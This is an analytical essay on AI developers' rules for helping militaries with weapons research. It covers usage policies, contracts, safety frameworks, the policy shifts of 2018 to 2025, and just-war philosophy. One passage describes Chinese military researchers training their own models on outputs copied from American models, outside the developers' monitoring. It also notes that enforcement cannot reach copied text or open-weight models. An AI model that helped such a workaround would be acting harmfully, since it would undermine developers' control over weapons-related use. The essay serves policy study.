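# Allied and adversary militaries in AI developers' policies on weapons research

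## What military uplift is and where developers rule on it

Developers of the most capable AI models publish rules on how customers may use them. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, both forbid the general public to use their models to develop weapons. Both have also deployed models in the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI has extended some of its security work to allied governments, while Anthropic does not offer its models commercially in China. An engineer with an ordinary account, a US Army laboratory and a Chinese military institute could therefore ask for the same help with the same weapon and get different answers.

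Military uplift is how much more an armed force or weapons program can do, or how much faster it can do it, with an AI model than without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for. One of its tests for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" over the tools available in 2021. The same kind of comparison applies to armies. If an arms laboratory already runs a model that would get a project done in nine months, and a better model would get it done in eight, the better model provides one month of uplift.

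### Research and operations

Weapons research acceleration is the part of military uplift that speeds up the design, testing and development of weapons. Most of the rest is operational use, in which a model helps a force fight with what it already has by analyzing intelligence, planning, choosing targets and managing supplies.

Operational use has the longer record. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, traces it to a logistics program that the US military adopted in the 1990s. Project Maven followed in 2017, using neural networks to recognize and classify targets in battlefield data. Ukraine later used Palantir software to find Russian positions around Kherson by combining commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. Militaries have since begun using language models for the same kind of work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei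 on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the uses of the company's model, Claude, across the Department. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, Army scientists designed an experimental tool, COA-GPT, to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

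The Department of War (2026) pursues both kinds of uplift. In its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, it named "AI-enabled warfare" and "AI-enabled capability development" side by side and announced seven projects. Agent Network, an operations project, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal, a research project, aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". That phrase is a slogan for a project that had barely started, not a measurement, but it shows that a government wants to greatly accelerate weapons research as a goal in itself.

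Simulation is hard to classify as either military operations or weapons research, because officers can rehearse a campaign in a simulator and engineers can test a design in one before anybody builds it. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces an uncategorized list of military uses that includes simulated testing of systems under development alongside logistics, intelligence analysis and missile guidance. Amodei's "modeling and simulation" could also mean either rehearsing campaigns or testing designs.

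The distinction still matters because help with weapons design outlasts access to the model. An army that plans its operations with a model loses that help the day the developer cuts it off. The owner of a finished weapon design can keep building the weapon for decades, sell the design, or lose it to a spy.

### One munition, four requests

Suppose a model would cut the time needed to develop a guided munition from 24 months to 8. Requests for its help come from a US Army laboratory, the defense ministry of a Gulf state that partners with the United States, a Chinese military institute, and a non-state armed group. The munition is a conventional weapon, which here means any weapon that is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN).

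Suppose also that each of the four would take 24 months to finish the munition alone, so that each saves sixteen months. This is unrealistic, especially for the armed group, since few such groups could run a development program of that kind. Real requesters have different engineers, factories and models of their own, so they would save different amounts of time. Assuming an equal saving sets those differences aside, so that we can ask whether it makes a moral difference who is asking.

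Chinese military researchers do want to use American models, though an American developer might think it will never see a request from them. *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, in The Citizen, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found military-linked researchers using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own. Researchers from one unit of the People's Liberation Army had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize military source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside Chinese military networks. None of the cases in the report involves a munition, and GPT-3.5 is a very old model.

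### Usage policies

Developers use three kinds of document to decide who gets help. The most familiar is the usage policy, a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes a weapons ban in its standards for all users, covering anyone who would "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit weapons development, procurement and use, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE", where the E stands for explosives. Under either policy, all four requesters should get a refusal if they use ordinary accounts.

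Both companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and must approve any national security use. A reader of either company's usage policy therefore learns the default rules but little about what exceptions a particular ministry has obtained.

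A developer can enforce these rules only where it can see how its model is used. Anthropic monitors its service for violations, blocks some outputs in real time, and can warn, throttle, suspend or expel a user. These measures don't cover text that a user has already copied out, so the Chinese researchers could train their own systems on American outputs. They also don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on machines the developer can't monitor.

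The wording of the policies is also ambiguous. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a US military trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-weight models, and a company spokesperson replied that this use would have to comply with the usage policy. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker points out that it is hard to tell whether it did. The answer depends on whether a tool that turns spoken commands into digital ones helps to build a weapon, or can be considered separately from the weapon it serves. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, thinks companies keep such language vague on purpose to leave their leaders more options. She relies on public reporting for this, and motive is difficult to establish from outside. The same ambiguity would arise often in a munition program, because much of the work is ordinary data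 analysis, scheduling and software, and a request for any single piece need not look like weapons work.

### Government contracts

A contract replaces the developer's default policy for one customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the central clauses of one such contract, which allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Such terms are called all lawful use. In their pure form, they let a government use a model for anything its law permits, with no further limits from the developer. OpenAI says its own version does have limits, and it lists three red lines, or uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

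Designing a guided munition crosses none of the three, and it is lawful work for a US Army laboratory. The published wording therefore appears to permit the first of the four requests, although OpenAI by default forbids everyone else from using its models to develop weapons. The model might still refuse, because OpenAI keeps control of its technical safeguards.

A developer can shape the conditions of use far more closely through a contract than through a public policy. OpenAI supplies the Department only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. It runs its own classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses) and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the customer. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. This is a real sanction for operational use but a weaker one for weapons research, because the design may be finished by the time the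 developer learns of the breach.

The developer also has to get the military to accept its terms. In the January memorandum, the Department of War ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days and asked for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic resisted such language, and a public dispute followed.

For the Gulf ministry and the Chinese institute, the question is whether they can get a contract at all. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (July 2026) says the company expects to work with the United States and its allies, but being an ally is not enough, because OpenAI also weighs a government's record on rights and oversight. The company draws no categorical line between offense and defense because the same capability can count as either, depending on its purpose, so the ministry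 could not secure a contract just by calling its munition defensive. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published with the principles, lists allied work mostly in cyber defense and biodefense, which are different from munitions work.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The remaining document, the frontier safety framework, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated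 risks.

A usage policy or a contract governs a customer's conduct, while a framework governs the model itself before anyone uses it. Only a framework lets the developer withhold a capability from everyone at once, but it covers only the dangers on its list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists only CBRN, cyberattack and harmful manipulation as misuse risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to covering the munition, because it names weapons development among the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power. Of those fields, however, the company currently evaluates only AI research. A model could stay below every threshold that these companies currently test for and still save each of the four requesters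 sixteen months.

Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary and says it leaves concerns other than catastrophic risk to its usage policy and other work. Such frameworks have nonetheless acquired some legal weight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that they served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

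### Actor-neutral and actor-relative standards

A standard is actor-neutral if its verdict on a capability or act is the same no matter who has the capability or performs the act. It is actor-relative if the verdict depends on who receives the help, for example whether the state is an ally or a rival.

Real policies mix actor-neutral and actor-relative rules. Anthropic's ban on designing weapons is actor-neutral on its own, since all four requesters would break it in the same way, but an earlier provision for government contracts in the same document makes the policy as a whole actor-relative. A developer's choice of safeguards can also depend on identity, even when it follows from capability thresholds, which look neutral because a model's test score does not change with who uses it. Among the protections that OpenAI lists is "trust-based access", the claim that a release is safe because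 the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. Developers who agree on what a model can do could therefore still disagree about whom to trust with it.

Actor-relative rules are not inherently arbitrary. Few people object when a wholesaler sells morphine to a hospital but not to a stranger, because the hospital has trained staff, keeps records and treats patients, all of which affect what will happen to the drug. A developer that helps the Army laboratory and turns away the Chinese institute needs similar facts behind the labels "ally" and "rival": what each recipient would do with the munition, who could restrain that recipient, whether its neighbors would arm in response, and how long the design would stay where the developer sent it.

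All four requests involve the same munition and the same saving of sixteen months, so what, if anything, makes some of them harmful to grant? One possible answer is that getting better weapons sooner is bad in all four cases, and a developer should refuse everyone. Another is that it is bad in all four, but in some of them a good purpose outweighs the harm. A third is that saving time is harmless in itself, so everything depends on the use. These positions can lead to the same refusals while disagreeing about what is wrong with the requests.

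## From refusing military work to choosing which militaries to help, 2018 to 2025

In the summer of 2018, Google's published principles would have required it to refuse all four requesters of the munition. By the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all held Pentagon contracts, and both Google and OpenAI had declared that democracies should lead in AI. The companies changed their policies in small steps, and at several of these steps, the reason a company gave did not match what its new policy allowed.

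### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google took a contract to identify objects in drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. The tech site Gizmodo revealed the work the following March. The Washington Times (2018) reported that by early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire. In May, Fortune (2018) cited a Gizmodo report that about a dozen employees were resigning.

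Google answered that its technology was for "non-offensive" purposes only. Shoker thinks such claims either serve to quiet critics or rest on a serious misunderstanding of how people and machines share decisions in war. The employees objected to helping their own government with surveillance that might end in someone's death, and were not worried about a foreign army.

On June 7, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that the company would finish the Maven work but not seek follow-on contracts. The principles Google released the same day ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". They named no allies or rivals, so the weapons rule applied to all actors alike.

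In the same document, however, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge might not even have ruled out Maven, because software that labels objects in a video does not itself injure anyone, although an officer may order a strike based on the label.

### What AI workers thought of military work

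Three thousand signatures at one company are weak evidence about AI workers in general. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of the wider industry for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 responded. Of those, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 percent felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The researchers acknowledge that, with a response rate of 4 percent, the people who answered may well have differed from those who didn't in the attitudes under study.

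The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract and said whether they would work on it. Among those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing, compared with 42 percent of those who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. These groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is wide. Doing the project with US allies instead of for the United States alone made no significant difference. The respondents evidently cared what the technology was for. None of the contracts involved a rival, so it is unknown whether they would also have cared about helping one.

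Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to take on Pentagon work. Among those who already felt positive about it, 40 percent chose a growing threat to the United States from foreign adversaries, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. An appeal to rivalry would thus have worked mainly on people who already felt positive about the work.

The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. The 1,178 respondents were software engineers drawn from Silicon Valley firms, defense contractors and graduates of leading computer science programs, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). At the three large software companies in the study, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET, which later compared the two surveys, reports that RAND's response rate was 1.1 percent. It also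 reports that 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but that they were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of protective uses, including intercepting unmanned weapons by force.

Both surveys are more than five years old and were finished before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they reveal little about what staff think now. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter on military AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes. The signers were self-selected, so the letter doesn't show what the rest of the staff believe. Still, they asked only for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, whereas the Google employees who signed the 2018 letter wanted no warfare technology at all.

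### OpenAI's two changes in 2024

OpenAI began with a stricter rule than Google's. When Shoker joined the company in 2021, it prohibited all military use. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy barred users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change on January 12.

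OpenAI at first presented the change as an editing matter. Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI said the old ban on "military" uses had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. None of these explanations mentioned democracies, allies or China.

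The new text didn't favor any state either. Felix said that the ban on developing weapons covered any use, "including by the military", so a US Army laboratory that wanted help with the munition should still have been refused. The Washington Times (2025) later wrote, incorrectly, that OpenAI had also erased its ban on weapons development. However, OpenAI now allowed some work related to weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the company could now support a military's operations as long as the task was not weapons development in a narrow sense. She thought it would be disingenuous to claim that such support didn't involve weapons, because command and control is part of a weapon system.

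OpenAI (2024) made its argument about democracies on October 24, 2024, nine months after the rule change and the same day the Biden White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. "Democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development," the company wrote, adding that it wanted to support American and allied efforts. Its examples of suitable work were mild, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. It also repeated its ban on using its technology to develop weapons. OpenAI now had a reason to prefer the United States and its allies as government partners, though on paper its weapons rule still applied equally to everyone.

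OpenAI tested that rule six weeks later. Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) announced that OpenAI's models would help American and allied forces detect, assess and respond to aerial attacks, chiefly by drones. Anduril, an American defense technology company, would supply its data on drone threats for training. This time the companies named China as the rival, writing of an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and of "adversaries who don't share our commitment to freedom and democracy".

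According to NextGen Defense, a spokesperson said the work complied with OpenAI's policies because it was about defending against unmanned aerial threats. But the weapons ban that OpenAI had restated in October made no exception for defensive weapons. If the models made a system better at shooting drones down, OpenAI was helping to develop a weapon, and the project was weapons research acceleration. If they only summarized incoming data for the operators, it was operational use. The announcement doesn't make clear which of these the models were going to do.

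### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic left its public rules in place and wrote exceptions into contracts. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, and it made two models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The ban on designing or using weapons still applied to these customers. The company justified the change in terms of public service and peace, saying, for example, that early warning of military activity might open "a window for diplomacy". It also wrote in passing of AI changing how "elected governments" serve people, a faint reference to democracy that came four months before OpenAI's explicit one.

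Anthropic then expanded its government work to more customers and tasks. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analytics company with large defense contracts, gave US intelligence and defense agencies access to Claude within Palantir's platform. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models exclusively for the US government. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that by October the company was planning to let the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude, with a human in the loop, and use it to simulate war games. Within about sixteen months Anthropic had gone from analyzing foreign intelligence to preparing for cyber operations. Apart from the cyber tools, which some would call weapons, these are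 all operational uses rather than weapons design.

### Google's deleted pledge and the Pentagon awards

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including its weapons pledge. Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the list with a general test, under which the company would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and judge case by case whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google cited global competition for AI leadership, in which it said "democracies should lead", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. OpenAI had published nearly the same sentence the previous October, with "fairness" in place of "equality". Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson referred it to a company blog post that did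 not mention them.

Google cited democracies in explaining its revised principles, but the principles don't limit its work to them. Read literally, they would let Google consider the munition for any of the four requesters, provided the project passed the test. Nobody expects Google to design munitions for a Chinese military institute, and American law would forbid it, but the 2018 text also ruled it out and the revised principles do not. Meta, by contrast, has named the countries whose governments may use its models for security work.

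On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. The office's chief spoke of using AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems, and said the purpose was to help the Department "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". The office gave few other specifics (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the money went to weapons research.

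### Why the companies changed their minds

The companies loosened their rules, but only for some states. Both facts need explaining, and an explanation can account well for one but poorly for the other.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 left a democracy suddenly needing weapons to survive and may well have made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley, but there is little direct evidence that it changed any of these policies. OpenAI kept its full ban for almost two more years, and neither OpenAI nor Google mentioned Ukraine when explaining its change. In July 2026 OpenAI did list the "global threat environment" among the causes of its evolving approach, but that phrase is vague and was written in hindsight. ExecutiveGov also reported that more than three-quarters of the engineers in each of RAND's groups already considered Russia and China serious threats before the invasion.

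Political pressure explains some steps better than others. Google dropped its pledge two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Asia Times also points to donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the inauguration fund and by its president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. However, OpenAI deleted its military ban and Anthropic wrote its first exceptions while Joe Biden was president, so pressure from Trump cannot account for either. Both parties have taken an interest in these companies. The Biden memorandum encouraged the kind of work that OpenAI offered to do, and in June 2024 OpenAI appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. This looks more like cooperation than coercion, which came in 2026, when the government stopped using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract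 terms. In May of that year the Pentagon announced partnerships with eight technology companies, and Fortune (2026) does not list Anthropic among them.

Revenue clearly played some part. Within days of OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite, Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* observed that the change could open up a lucrative defense market. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules. But a company that only wanted money would sell to as many governments as it lawfully could. Anthropic says it gave up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, it lost more than the maximum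 it could have earned from its 2025 Pentagon award, though it did not say what period the figure covers. A firm might also accept such a loss to win favor in Washington, but the loss is still evidence that revenue was not the only motive.

In 2025, Anthropic's side favored better models as the explanation. A source told Axios that the company was reconsidering its policies because AI had become more capable and reliable, which made more national security uses safe. This plausibly explains the timing, since few armies would want an assistant that often invents facts. But in 2024 Anthropic had treated greater capability as a reason for caution, limiting its first exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of its frontier safety framework. A more reliable model is also more useful to any army that gets it, so reliability alone cannot explain why Anthropic would help the American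 army and refuse the Chinese one.

Competition with China can explain why the companies chose to help some militaries and not others. It is also the reason for which they left the clearest written evidence, in the Anduril announcement and, less directly, in Google's revision. But they gave this reason late, which weakens the explanation. China was already a rival in 2018, when Google pledged not to build weapons for anyone, and OpenAI did not mention rivals or democracies when it lifted its military ban in January 2024. Most plausibly, useful models and a willing, well-funded customer gave the companies reasons to relax their rules, and the rivalry with China gave them a principle for deciding whom to serve. They may have held that principle before they published it.

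## Whether faster weapons research is a harm in itself or only in a rival's hands

Rivalry with China gave AI companies a convenient principle for choosing which militaries to help, but that principle may not be right. Philosophers have written more about soldiers than about the people who design or supply their weapons. Still, their work supports at least four answers to what, if anything, is wrong with helping someone finish a guided munition in 8 months instead of 24.

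The strictest view is a presumption against weapons research, under which such research is always harmful, or at least presumed harmful until someone shows otherwise. A developer who accepts it should refuse to help a US Army laboratory, a Chinese institute, a Gulf ministry or an armed group, or should demand a very good justification from each.

On the expected-use view, the harm of speeding up research on a munition is proportional to the unjust killing and coercion that the munition will probably make possible. The developer has to estimate this for each requester, and the estimates will probably differ.

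On the loyalty view, helping to develop a munition is wrong only when it threatens people to whom the developer has special duties, such as its fellow citizens. An American company may then help the Army laboratory but must refuse the Chinese institute, and a Chinese company should do the reverse.

On the neutral-tool view, designing weapons faster is neither good nor bad, because only the people who use a weapon do right or wrong with it. The developer could therefore grant all four requests, and the blame for any atrocity would fall on whoever commits it.

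On both the expected-use and loyalty views, whether faster weapons research is a harm depends on whose research it is, but a state's being a rival matters in itself only on the loyalty view.

### John Forge's case against designing weapons

John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks nobody should do weapons research. He defended this position against Jai Galliott, a military ethicist who has worked for armed forces, in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021).

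Forge's first premise is that harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm as it causes. He applies the same standard to providing the means to harm. A weapon is such a means because its primary purpose is to kill. Deterrence is a derivative purpose, since a rifle deters people only because it can kill them. So a designer needs good reason to believe that the weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. Forge thinks no designer can have such a reason, because a design can be reproduced "many times over, at different times and places".

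The argument depends mostly on this last step. Forge accepts that the Soviet factories building T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion were justified. But after the war, the Soviet Union used T-34s against the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. A design can also outlast the government it was made for. Paul Mauser's carbine dates from 1898, under the Kaiser, and Nazi death squads later carried it in the occupied Soviet Union, where they murdered at least a million people. Forge objects that a weapons designer creates a new means of killing without being able to know who will use it, though he doesn't hold Mauser responsible for those murders.

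Forge gives two answers to the objection that people need weapons to defend themselves. In *The Morality of weapons research*, he argues that no weapon is inherently defensive, so there is no such thing as defensive weapons research. He also thinks that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so a designer who stays out of the work does nothing wrong even if people die for lack of the weapon. Galliott disagrees because he thinks that people who can reduce harm have a duty to do so, and that less reputable designers will take over if responsible ones withdraw.

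Forge's position is hard to reconcile with his own example. A tank has to be designed before it can be built, so if the Soviet Union was right to build T-34s, it is odd to say that its engineers should never have designed them. *The Real Costs of War*, which also opposes weapons design, concedes that some readers will still think research for a just war is justified, and replies that the research has unknowable future costs that cannot be ignored. That is fair, but the research's unknowable future benefits count too.

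The argument also has a gap. The first premise requires only that a weapon prevent as much harm as it causes, but Forge then objects that no designer can expect a weapon to have *only* justified uses. A munition could have some unjust uses and still prevent more harm than it causes. The argument therefore supports only a presumption against weapons research, which strong evidence could overturn. Forge once described the duty not to provide the means to harm as not absolutist, but according to Leveringhaus's review of his 2019 book, he had come to consider weapons research neither permissible nor excusable.

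Galliott objects that the same reasoning would condemn car designers, since cars also kill people. Forge replies that cars are not made for killing. By that test, a general-purpose AI model is more like a car than a rifle, so building one does not make its developer a weapons designer. But a developer that knowingly applies the model to a munition is helping to design that munition.

Forge's argument concerns new weapons, but the developer in the munition example only speeds up work that each requester would finish in 24 months anyway. Most misuses of the design decades later would therefore happen with or without the developer's help. The help means that the munition exists sixteen months earlier and that the engineers have time for other work. Having the munition earlier could decide a war, or make no difference if peace holds. If the engineers move straight on to the next weapon, the developer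 has brought that one forward too. A real armed group, however, could probably never finish the munition alone, so the developer would be giving it the whole weapon and Forge's argument would apply in full.

### Soldiers on just and unjust sides

If the harm depends on how people use a weapon, it matters whether both sides in a war are equally entitled to fight. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) set the terms of the modern debate, thinks soldiers on both sides are equally entitled. The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* (2016) defines this doctrine as the view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other and are equally liable to be killed, whether or not their cause is just. Walzer argues that a soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by becoming "a dangerous man", and soldiers on each side are dangerous to the other. He adds that governments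 conscript, pressure and deceive soldiers, so the war itself is not the soldiers' crime.

*The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) rejects the view that soldiers lose their right not to be killed by becoming dangerous to the enemy. In an example McMahan takes from Walzer, a bank guard who reaches for his gun becomes dangerous to the robber, but the robber doesn't gain a right to shoot him. McMahan thinks the same is true in war. Soldiers who resist an aggressor have done nothing to lose their rights, so the aggressor's soldiers act wrongly in killing them. Pressure and ignorance may excuse the aggressor's soldiers from blame, but they don't make the killing permissible.

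The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler objection to Walzer. An army may kill civilians as a side effect only if its objective is important enough to justify their deaths. Iraq's capture of Kuwaiti oil could not justify any innocent deaths, so Iraqi soldiers could not have met this condition however carefully they fought.

Neither philosopher's view implies that a supplier should treat the two sides alike. Walzer's principle of equality protects soldiers, who often have little choice about fighting, whereas a company chooses its customers. Tomaselli similarly argues that people in wartime industries have more freedom to refuse, because they are not under military command or in the confusion of battle. Walzer does count munitions workers among those "engaged in the business of war", as *Hands up who wants to die?* notes, and therefore as legitimate targets. But he also accepts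 that aggression is a crime, so someone could agree with him that American and Chinese pilots would have equal rights in a war over Taiwan and still think it wrong to arm whichever side was the aggressor.

McMahan's view has more direct consequences for suppliers, because he thinks people are liable to attack if they are responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they carry weapons. His example is the 1954 coup in Guatemala, in which the United States was the aggressor. Executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organize the coup, and he thinks they were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out. A developer that knowingly sped up an aggressor's weapons program would share responsibility in the same way.

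The size of the developer's share is harder to determine. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) measures a cause's share by taking the probability of the outcome given that cause alone and dividing it by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes that together produced the outcome. If a crash was 90 percent likely given the driver's drunkenness alone and 20 percent likely given a rainstorm alone, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent, and the storm about 18 percent. In a worse storm, the same drunkenness would have contributed less. A supplier's share also depends on outside circumstances, such as how ready the army already was to attack, so a developer can't assume that its share is small just because it only helped with the engineering.

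McMahan's theory is harder to apply before a war than during one. There may be no war to judge when the developer receives the request, and the munition may stay in service for decades, so the developer has to estimate which wars each state is likely to fight. In *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* (2007), McMahan argues that when soldiers can't be sure their war is just, refusing to fight carries less moral risk. This seems to support a presumption against weapons work as well, though a supplier who refuses risks leaving a victim of aggression without weapons.

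McMahan thinks the laws of war must treat both sides alike, because most soldiers believe their cause is just. A policy of helping only the just side faces a similar problem, since developers in every country would be tempted to conclude that their own side is the just one.

### The supplier's complicity

James Christensen, a political theorist at the University of Essex, argues in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that everyone has a right to security, that states need weapons to protect it, and that some trade in arms is therefore permissible. He doesn't think abolishing weapons is a realistic alternative, because a state could secretly keep its arsenal or rearm later. But he argues that the same right limits the trade, because a company or government that arms a regime which attacks its neighbors or kills its own citizens makes those crimes easier and becomes complicit in them.

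Defenders of arms sales to oppressive governments often argue that a state has a duty to protect its own citizens and that a brutal regime can sometimes help it do so. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States increased arms sales to several such governments on these grounds, including Uzbekistan's, even though a 2006 State Department report described torture there as systematic.

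Christensen has four objections:

- Arming such a regime may not make citizens safer, because it can help terrorists who oppose the regime to find recruits.
- People have a right to adequate security, not to as much security as possible.
- The state may have other ways to provide it.
- Even if it has none, its duty is to protect people by permissible means. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child.

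These objections are compatible with some loyalty to one's own country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we usually think people may be somewhat partial to their fellow citizens when deciding whether to go to war. By the same reasoning, a developer might favor its own country when choosing between two customers who would both use the munition justly. Loyalty would not justify arming an ally that was likely to attack innocent people. It is also unclear to whom a company with customers and staff around the world owes loyalty.

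Suppliers also commonly argue that the customer would otherwise buy elsewhere. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin immaterial. "They could buy CS gas from the US," he said. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that suppliers rarely know it to be true. For instance, an extra seller may lower the price and let the regime buy more. He adds that a sale can insult the regime's victims even if it leaves them no worse off materially.

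The insult matters, but far less than whether the weapons kill more people. As far as consequences go, the inconsequence argument works for an AI developer only if its model gives the Chinese institute no uplift, meaning that a competitor's model would let the institute finish just as soon.

### When the recipient's government changes

Suppose a developer helps the Gulf ministry, and five years later a coup brings in rulers who fire the munition at their own people. For Forge, outcomes like this make weapons research wrong. On the neutral-tool view, only the new rulers are to blame. On the loyalty view, the developer has reason to regret its help only if the new rulers threaten the developer's country. An American developer would therefore have nothing to regret if they stayed friendly to the United States and killed only their own citizens, which is a serious objection to this view.

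The expected-use view judges a decision separately from its result. Christensen similarly distinguishes what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the evidence. If the developer looked carefully and the ministry's government seemed stable and restrained, it was reasonable to help, even though the result was terrible. But the developer has to consider the risk over the whole life of the design. To take an invented figure, if the chance of a violent regime coming to power is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 45 percent.

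A recipient can get worse while the supplies continue, as happened in Hong Kong. In July 2015, Britain issued a license for unlimited sales of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong. During the mass protests of 2019, the authorities fired thousands of rounds of tear gas. That June, Britain said it would stop issuing new licenses for such equipment, but it did not revoke the existing ones. Britain could not claim surprise, because the police had already used British tear gas on peaceful protesters in 2014.

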